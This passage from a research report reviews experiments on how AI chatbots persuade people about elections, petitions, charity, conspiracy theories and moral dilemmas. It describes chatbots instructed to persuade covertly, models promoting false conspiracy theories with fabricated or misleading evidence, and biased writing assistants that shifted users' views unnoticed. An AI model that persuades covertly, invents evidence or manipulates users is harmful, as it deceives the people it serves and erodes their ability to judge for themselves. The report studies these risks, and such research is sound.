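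Chatbots arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters towards him and vice versa, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the United States, the AI arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, an effect several times larger than that of a typical political advert. Voters in Canada and Poland shifted about ten points towards the candidate they had liked less. In a fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, support among people who began as sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, as Petrova (2025) reported in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*.

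One plausible reason for this pattern is that persuasion gets harder as people know more about a subject. By 2024, Americans had heard about Trump almost daily for nine years, so an AI could tell them little that was new, whereas many people in Massachusetts had probably never thought much about psychedelics. The experiments used different questions in different countries, so they don't test this explanation directly. If it's right, chatbots will have the most influence on questions people haven't yet thought about, and rapid AI progress would raise many of those.

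In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warned that the chatbots' claims were sometimes inaccurate, particularly when the AI supported right-wing positions. A voter who moved four points may therefore have done so partly because of inaccurate claims, and some of what looked like persuasion would be closer to manipulation by this report's definitions.

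### From opinions to actions

Participants give up nothing when they move a slider on a screen, and they may move it partly to please the researchers, so donating money is a better test. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They chose this charity because the canvassing firm knew it well, having raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with one of 18 canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about an unrelated topic.

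Compared with the control group, participants gave 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking with the AI, so the AI's effect was about three times as large. An earlier version of the paper gave 6.4 and 17.2 pence, a ratio of 2.7, and the margin of error on the canvassers' figure ran from zero to almost 13 pence. The ratio is therefore much less certain than the finding that the AI raised more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk with than the canvassers, which counts somewhat against the idea that it raised more simply by presenting more facts.

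The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, took part in that research and in a separate study of petitions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults across two experiments. The experiments used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, pig welfare and the voting system. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade people to sign without revealing that aim. To be counted as signing, people then had to go to a separate page, type their name and email address, agree to receive messages from the organisation and click to sign.

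In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, it raised the share by 19.7 points, from about 21% to about 40%, according to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, a news report on AISI's research (Faisal, 2026). The larger effect in the second experiment may not be due to better models, because the researchers had also changed the AI's instructions and two of the petitions.

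The petition results are among the most striking in this literature, but they are weaker evidence about beliefs than about actions. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, a small shift. The AI increased signing mainly among people who already agreed with the cause, and changed opinions mainly among people who did not. So the additional signatures came mostly from people acting on views they already held. For example, someone who already thinks that farmers should treat pigs better, but would normally have closed the page, signs after a seven-minute conversation. This fits Binder's point that a persuader can change what people do without changing what they believe.

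The two effects also seem to have different causes. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies, such as appealing to emotion, helping people plan exactly how they would act, or giving facts about the issue. Giving facts was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Instructing the chatbot to combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Across strategies, the effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with the effect on signing. But with only eight strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate one. The safer conclusion is that a chatbot's measured effect on opinions is a poor guide to what it can get people to do.

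AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) presents these findings alongside the rest of the Institute's research over two years, which comprises dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. AISI concludes that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. This conclusion is limited to that setting and to what AI can do when it has someone's attention.

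### Why earlier studies found no difference

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that directly compared the two. In the combined estimate, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with a margin of about 0.07 either way, so any average difference was tiny.

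Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so that average may not hold for AI in general. Newer experiments might give a different answer partly because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and the models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of them now old. The newer work also used stronger human opponents, but that should have made the AI look worse, so it cannot explain the AI's lead.

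The format is another possible explanation. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message, usually under 200 words, which leaves an AI little room to use its speed or to answer a particular person's doubts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation was more persuasive than a static message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

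Hölbling and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of format, model and subject by fitting them all at once. They estimated that conversation was much more persuasive than single messages. But their statistical model has six coefficients for 12 results, so it can fit almost anything. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other factors are equal, which is hard to believe. Taken at face value, it predicts an effect of about zero for a political conversation with Claude 3 (0.442 − 0.221 − 0.236 = −0.015), so conversation alone does not seem to have been enough to make chatbots more persuasive than people. The newer experiments combined conversation with better models, long replies and an instruction to fill those replies with information. Nobody has repeated an old experiment exactly with a new model and the same human opponents, which would be the cleanest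 way to find out how much of the change is due to AI progress.

### How long the changes last

A shift in opinion that disappears overnight matters little unless it comes just before an election. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024) first made researchers take lasting effects seriously. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later.

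Chatbots' effects on political opinions have proved less durable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a published summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

The longest follow-up comes from the contests with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The humans' effects had also faded substantially. Participants who had discussed Save the Children received another £1 to keep or give away, and the earlier conversation no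 longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Together, these figures suggest that people lose most of the change quickly but keep a small part of it for much longer. If they lost 60% of what remained each month, only 1% would be left after five months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and questions. The researchers had not originally planned the long follow-up, and people who accept an invitation months later may differ from those who don't.

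The change in conspiracy beliefs lasted while changes in political opinion faded, perhaps because a person who learns that a piece of evidence is false can remember that, and seldom meets anyone who says otherwise. Someone whose view on immigration has shifted goes back to the same newspaper and the same friends, which may shift it back. If this is right, chatbots will have more lasting effects on beliefs that little else in a person's life supports. This is only a guess, and nobody has compared the two kinds of belief in one experiment.

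All these follow-ups measure the lasting effect of one conversation, or at most a few. If people come back before that effect has worn off, as Barnes expected, the small remaining effects might add up, or people might get used to the arguments and stop responding. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research. The answer matters more for the long-term influence of chatbots than whether the first shift is 10 points or 13.

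### Attention, stakes and opposition

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of conversation would be hard to get outside a paid survey. But payment doesn't fully explain why people kept talking, since participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* could leave after two turns with their full fee and stayed for seven on average. Tadepalli adds that people who sign up to discuss an issue may not hold their views very strongly, and that they treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. The election experiments partly address the concern about weakly held views, because people with a preferred candidate still shifted, though not by much in the United States.

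The stakes in these experiments are also small. Giving away 21 pence or signing a petition is a real action, but a much less serious one than changing a vote, refusing a vaccine or turning down a job abroad to look after a parent. People may think harder about such decisions and ask others for advice, which would weaken a chatbot's influence, but they may also rely on it more because they have more to gain from good advice. Researchers can't ethically test this by randomly assigning people to be pushed towards life-changing decisions.

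The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A debater competing for a £1,000 prize is a demanding opponent, but a sister who has known the woman with the frail mother for forty years has advantages that practice can't provide. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts.

Finally, no opponent challenged the AI in these experiments. Even in the contests with debaters, the AI and the human talked separately with different participants, who heard only one side before giving their answer. In an election or a family argument, someone would challenge the AI's claims. The follow-up results may partly reflect other views that participants heard in the months after the experiment. A direct debate could favour the human, who would need to expose only a few bad claims to make a listener doubt the rest. It could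 also favour the AI, because a person who types 34 words a minute would be very unlikely to manage to answer 37 claims in 15 minutes.

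## Experiments on what makes chatbots more persuasive

AI models already beat champion debaters in typed conversation, and how much their lead grows depends on what makes them persuasive. If it is mainly model size, chatbots will become more persuasive as companies use more computing power for training. If it is tuning or a well-chosen instruction, people can already make a chatbot persuasive.

The largest attempt to separate these causes is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The paper lists 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 individuals. The researchers also used AI to extract and check 466,769 factual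 claims from the conversations. They estimated the separate effects of a model's size, its post-training, its instructions and the information it had about the person.

| What changed | Effect without the change, in points | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the replies of an open model | 7.3 | 2.3 |
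| A second model choosing the replies of a company's finished model | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

### Model size

Researchers usually express a model's scale as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into its initial training. Companies also post-train their models in different ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. The researchers therefore took open models of many sizes and gave them all the same conversational training. Among these, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.8 points. Across all 17 models in the analysis it added 1.59 points, with a margin of error from 1.07 to 2.13. The predicted gain from multiplying compute by *k* is then

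1.59 × log₁₀(*k*)

The leading models of the time moved people by 10.6 points. Each tenfold increase in compute is predicted to add 1.59 points, so ten times the compute would bring the effect to about 12.2 points, and a hundred times would bring it to 13.8. Doubling the compute would add only about half a point. To double the effect, a developer would need 10.6 ÷ 1.59 = 6.7 tenfold increases, or nearly five million times the compute.

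Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, even this modest trend was too weak to detect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was thought to be the same size, by 3.5 points. Going by the trend for size, a gain that large would take about 160 times the compute. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two versions, and the change may have had nothing to do with persuasion.

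Earlier work on single messages had found even less benefit from model size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which fairly small models can already do. The results for both messages and conversations follow a logarithmic trend, so each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before. The slope seems steeper for conversations, perhaps because a model has to respond to whatever the other person says.

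Compute is also an imperfect measure of ability, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, instead compared persuasion with general capability on nine controversial topics. It found a strong positive correlation, with reasoning models doing best. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also credit recent gains in capability for chatbots' persuasiveness. They tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. A similar study of an older model had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

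Two details weaken this explanation. The video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, so the chatbots may have won because they had more time. Grok 4 was also the least persuasive model overall, although its developer had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a hard test of expert knowledge. General ability probably helps, but it doesn't determine how persuasive a model is.

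### Training a chatbot to persuade

Kokotajlo expected feedback from large numbers of conversations to make AI more persuasive, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion* includes a small test of this. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o and recorded how far each participant's opinion moved. They used this data to train a second version of GPT-4o, called a reward model, to predict from an unfinished conversation how persuasive it would be. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

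Suppose someone objects that a new railway would cost too much. The chatbot drafts two replies, one expressing sympathy for taxpayers and the other stating how much the country loses each year to traffic jams. If the reward model predicts that the first will shift the person's view by six points and the second by eight, the chatbot sends the second. Filtering out weaker replies in this way makes the chatbot more persuasive without the chatbot itself learning anything.

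This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models. It made the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took about 50 times as much compute to train. At the price Barnes assumed for paid conversations, the data for the reward model would cost about $190,000, which many companies and political parties could afford.

However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so a large model chose every reply the "small" system gave. Running the whole system on a laptop would require a small reward model too, and these experiments do not show how well that would work. When the researchers instead retrained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the gain was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

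The reward model also helped much less with models that companies had already fine-tuned. The researchers suggest that these models write 12 very similar drafts, which leaves little to choose between. But the reward model only compared drafts written under the same instruction, so it could not learn when to switch from telling a story to giving statistics. A developer who let it compare drafts written under different instructions would probably get a larger gain.

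### Instructions and personal information

Changing a chatbot's instructions requires no training. The researchers tried eight strategies and found that telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views at length before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Skilled human canvassers use both techniques, so the result may reflect how badly the models carried them out.

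The same instruction doesn't make every model more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues used it word for word, GPT-4.1 became less persuasive, with an effect of 12.7 percentage points instead of 17.1. It made little difference to the other three models in that experiment.

Personal information made chatbots more persuasive by much less than many people have feared since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed to target voters by personality. The researchers gave models the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, sometimes with nine further details such as age and party. No version added more than one point. People also reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so even a chatbot with no advance information could adapt its arguments. And a short questionnaire provides much less information than a chatbot would learn from helping a woman look after her mother for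 two years. The experiments show only that a profile adds little to a nine-minute argument about politics, not that knowing someone well adds little.

### Why facts persuade

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them give more factual claims. When told to give information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained. This is consistent with the contests with debaters, where the AI lost its advantage when researchers limited its responses to human speed and length.

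The number of claims can't fully explain the gain. The reward model led the open models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that accounts for about a third of a point of the 2.3-point gain. The reward model must also have picked replies that were better in some other way, for example by answering the person's objection.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the explanation more directly. They repeated their 2024 experiment on debunking conspiracy theories with 2,193 new participants, removing possible causes one at a time. The effect persisted when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, or halved the length of its replies. It weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence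 or reasoning.

Each group in that experiment had about 130 people, and the researchers chose the sample size to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss from shorter replies. Still, the result suggests that a few relevant facts can persuade about as well as many. The researchers also found that a single message worked about as well as a whole conversation, which points to the same conclusion. That finding seems to conflict with *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, where conversations were much more persuasive than messages, but the messages differed. Participants in *Just the Facts* had already written down why they believed the theory, and the AI answered those reasons. In the political experiments, everyone on a given side of an issue got a general message. Conversation may help mainly by letting the AI find out what it needs to answer.

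### The cost in accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not. But the chatbots were usually less accurate when they were more persuasive. Instructing the newer version of GPT-4o to give information cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version.

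The researchers then estimated that the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal information would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who started out opposed. In such a conversation, the AI made 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. A person would therefore hear roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

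False claims don't seem to be what makes the AI persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of those it can state reliably. If so, better models could be both persuasive and accurate. Among the open models with identical conversational training, the larger ones were more accurate. Company-tuned models didn't follow that pattern. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which came out more than two years earlier.

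### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI that persuades with facts does better when the facts are on its side. It is the latest version of the study that counted against Mercier's theory. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned to an AI that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking.

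| Model | Rise in belief when promoting, in points | Fall in belief when debunking, in points | Claims rated false when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

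Without an instruction to be accurate, neither version of GPT-4o was detectably more persuasive on average when arguing for the truth. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no clear difference either, since the standard model tried to promote the theory 97% of the time. People can check whether an argument is coherent, as Mercier says, but they can't check a dozen unfamiliar facts during a conversation.

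Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. In about 15% of conversations, the model no longer argued for the theory and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it still had 64% of its earlier effect. It could mislead people by choosing suggestive true facts and leaving out the context, which a fact-checker looking at one claim at a time would not catch. This counts as manipulation under this report's definition.

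The researchers tested GPT-5.2 alongside the last three models in the table. They told it to promote the theory and allowed it to invent evidence, but unlike the other three, it mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a very capable model that resists such instructions. The other three companies had not done so, and someone running an open model could remove the safeguards.

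Some other results are more reassuring. In the first experiment, belief changed by 40 points or more in 16% of people after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to about six points below where it had started. However, that correction came immediately, from a source that admitted the deception, and people outside an experiment would seldom get one. Debunking also reduced the share of participants who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by no more than nine points with any model. These posts were imaginary, though, because the researchers did not want anyone to publish them.

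### Arguing back

Part of a chatbot's advantage may come from how people behave when they think they are talking to a machine. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with a person and others with an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking with an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

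Tomaino's explanation is that people argue back less when they don't expect to change the other side's mind, and they tend to see an AI's position as fixed. Someone who replies "but evening exercise helps me sleep" has to think of a reason for their own view, which strengthens it. Participants who were told that the AI could change its mind argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank. It also shrank when participants had the goal of persuading their partner, and it vanished when the AI sent a single message that they couldn't reply to.

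*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations about questions with right and wrong answers. People contradicted the persuader in 29% of conversations with an AI and 39% of those with a human. Here the AI and the humans wrote different things, so the gap may be partly because the AI made better arguments.

Another possible reason comes from Zakary Tormala's work with Lu at Stanford, which found that people were more open to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI because they saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them, according to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*. But in *Just the Facts*, warning people about the AI's aim did not protect them, as it should have if a lack of suspicion mattered greatly. Presenting the conversation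 as a debate didn't protect them either, which also counts against Tomaino's explanation. The subject may matter, because a person can always find another reason to exercise in the evening but has less to say when the AI shows that a piece of evidence is false.

Whichever explanation is right, this advantage depends on beliefs about AI that could change. Real chatbots often give way when users push back, so people may learn that arguing with them works. Experience with AI already seems to make some difference. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

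### Persuasion by much more capable systems

A rough comparison across a year suggests that persuasion has improved much more slowly than AI's ability to do software tasks. The newer GPT-4o moved British participants by 11.8 points in spring 2025. In the contests with debaters, which began that October, Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of much more capable models at 13.9 points. The issues differed and the later conversations were longer, so better models may not account for all of the two-point gain. The 2025 models in their most persuasive combinations had already reached an estimated 15.9 points. Over the same period, METR's time horizon for software tasks was doubling every few months.

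This makes it unlikely that training larger models in the same way would produce a sudden jump in how much one short conversation can change people's views. The trend covers models up to about the size of Grok-3. Beyond that, it might flatten if people can only change so much, or steepen if developers find a better kind of post-training. Steepening is a real possibility if AI takes over much of AI research, because an automated researcher could test many more training methods than the few that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried. It would still need people to test them on, or a reliable simulation of people, which might slow it down.

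The trend also comes from single conversations, so it doesn't show how much persuasive power a more capable system would gain from the months of contact that Barnes had in mind.

A group with a modest budget can already tune an open model to be as persuasive as a leading model from 2024, and the safeguards on today's leading models often fail to stop them from arguing for falsehoods. Cheaper tuning may add more to the risk of misuse than more capable AI does, because it lets more people build persuasive chatbots.

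## Experiments on moral judgement and unrequested influence

In most of the experiments so far, a chatbot argued for a position on politics or on a question of fact. The woman with the frail mother faces a moral choice instead, and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade her. It could still change her verdict on this one case, so that she decides it is all right to take the job. It could change a principle, such as how much a child's career should count against a parent's needs, which would also alter her verdicts on other families. Or it could change her conduct, so that she actually leaves for the job. Any of these can happen without the others. People often keep a principle but make an exception for themselves, and in the petition experiments many people acted without changing their opinions much.

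### Random advice on the trolley problem

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They showed one of six such answers to each of their American participants, who then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

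People who read an argument for the sacrifice found it more acceptable than those who read an argument against it. Whether the researchers attributed the argument to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser made little difference.

The experiment also tested whether people noticed the influence. When asked what they would have thought without the advice, 80% said they would have given the same verdict. But the verdicts people said they would have reached on their own still differed according to the advice they had been randomly assigned, which means many of them must have been wrong about how independent they were.

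Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but people who forgot the advice were probably the least affected by it, so the effect across the full sample would be smaller. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, but it had less effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who worried more about making wrong decisions were easier to influence, and this was unrelated to their trust in AI.

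### Shifting moral ratings in five minutes

The trolley experiment measured verdicts straight after people had read the advice. Teng and colleagues also wanted to know whether a change in moral judgement lasts. They recruited 53 young adults (average age 23) at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenes, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and had 13 seconds to rate how immoral the behaviour was, from 1 to 9. A five-minute conversation followed, in which the participant spoke and a chatbot replied in text. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed what had happened, while for the other four, a second chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

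The first chatbot was given the participant's rating. It was told to lower ratings above 5 by bringing up considerations such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under, and to raise ratings below 5 by bringing up others such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot had to sound neutral and never state its aim, which makes this stealth persuasion. Participants rated the scenes again straight after each conversation, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

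| Ratings | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency, same people | 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Pushed towards leniency, everyone who returned | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation, everyone who returned | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate shift was about 16 points towards strictness and five or six towards leniency, on a scale from 0 to 100. The shift towards strictness is larger than most effects on political opinions, but it was measured in only 26 people.

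Another problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway through regression to the mean. Someone who gives a hasty 8 may just have been feeling strict at that moment, and a second rating is more likely to be lower than higher. The paper's main index doesn't separate this drift from persuasion. It counts a fall from 8 to 7 as successful persuasion if the chatbot discussed the scene, but as a negative change if the conversation was about cats. The stable averages in the control group don't rule out drift, because high ratings can fall while low ones rise.

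The researchers addressed this in a supplementary analysis that compared the persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of 5. The immediate effect is probably real, because straight after the conversation the persuaded ratings had still moved more than the control ratings in both directions. The result for leniency only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

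The evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the control group fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues read this as persistence, but it also means that the two groups moved closer together. Suppose, for example, that the chatbot lowers ratings from 7.5 to 7.0 and they stay there, while comparable control ratings go from 7.5 to 7.4 and then to 7.1. The persuaded ratings have not recovered at all, yet the gap between the groups has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1. A proper test would compare the two groups' changes from the first rating to the third, but this analysis compared the second with the third. The paper also says the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant, and drift could have produced them.

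The control conversations were about pets, so they also can't rule out the possibility that spending five minutes thinking about a scene softens an extreme rating, even if the other party is completely even-handed.

Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues also concluded from this that participants were unaware of the influence. The ratings don't show that, because a person can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they had noticed. The question Krügel and colleagues asked their participants was a better test of awareness.

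People's views on how to punish the wrongdoers changed less than their ratings of immorality. The chatbot's overall effect on punishment ratings was modest straight after the conversation and undetectable two weeks later. The researchers point out that the chatbot was not trying to change these ratings. But if someone had come to think that hitting pupils is a more serious wrong, we might expect them to want a harsher penalty for it. The experiment provides evidence that people changed their verdicts on the scenes they had just discussed, but little evidence that their views changed more generally.

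### From verdicts to principles

Larger experiments published in 2026 come closer to testing effects on people's moral principles. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, and the other was utilitarian, favouring whatever produced the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two, exchanging about 49 messages each. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot, so drift towards the middle can't explain why the two groups' views differed afterwards.

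Each dilemma asks whether a harmful act is appropriate. In ten of them, the act does more good than harm, so rule-based and utilitarian thinking disagree. In the other ten, the benefit is too small and both reject the act. Psychologists use the two sets to calculate separate scores for utilitarian (*U*) and rule-based, or deontological (*D*), inclinations:

*U* = share of acts rejected when both theories reject them − share rejected when the theories disagree

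*D* = share rejected when the theories disagree ÷ (1 − *U*)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten acts that are wrong under both theories and five of the ten that are wrong under only one. Then *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and *D* is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. If that person then talks with the utilitarian chatbot and rejects only three of the second ten, *U* rises to 0.6 and *D* falls to 0.75.

The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule-based scores by 0.83 on a standardised scale, and the utilitarian one raised utilitarian scores by 0.84. Two weeks later, 72% and 81% of these gains remained, respectively. That is a much larger share than the roughly 40% of political persuasion that remained after a month, though the interval was also shorter.

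These scores may not measure principle, because people answered the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who remembers deciding two weeks ago that an act was acceptable can give the same answer again without having adopted any general rule. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have shown whether people applied the chatbot's reasoning to cases they had never discussed with it.

In the second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 policies after the dilemmas, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation and the death penalty. The chatbots had not mentioned any of these policies. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot made people more rule-minded, which lowered their support for ten of the 11 policies. Support for abortion rights fell the most, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy. The researchers had expected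 this, since people who care about consequences can still disagree about what they will be.

This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change a principle, but it is indirect. The researchers estimated how much the chatbot changed rule-mindedness and how strongly rule-mindedness was associated with opposition to the policies, then combined the two estimates instead of simply comparing the groups' policy ratings. Only the first estimate came from random assignment. Rule-minded people may oppose new policies for other reasons, such as a general dislike of change.

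Neither chatbot argued about policy, so these experiments are closer to the slight lean in the opening example than most persuasion studies are. A developer might build moral principles into a model just to make it behave well, and influence its users as a side effect. With enough users, this could shift many people's moral views in the same direction. However, the chatbots in these experiments had a far more consistent outlook than a chatbot with a slight lean would, and people went through 20 dilemmas in a row with them.

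### Writing assistants that take sides

People can also encounter a slanted AI when they haven't asked for advice. Suppose the woman is writing to her brother about their mother's care. She only wants help with her typing, but when she types "I think I should", her email program suggests an argument: "take this opportunity, because Mum would want me to".

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

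*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools while an assistant based on GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. That is almost 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as leading models shifted people's views in 2025 by openly arguing with them about politics.

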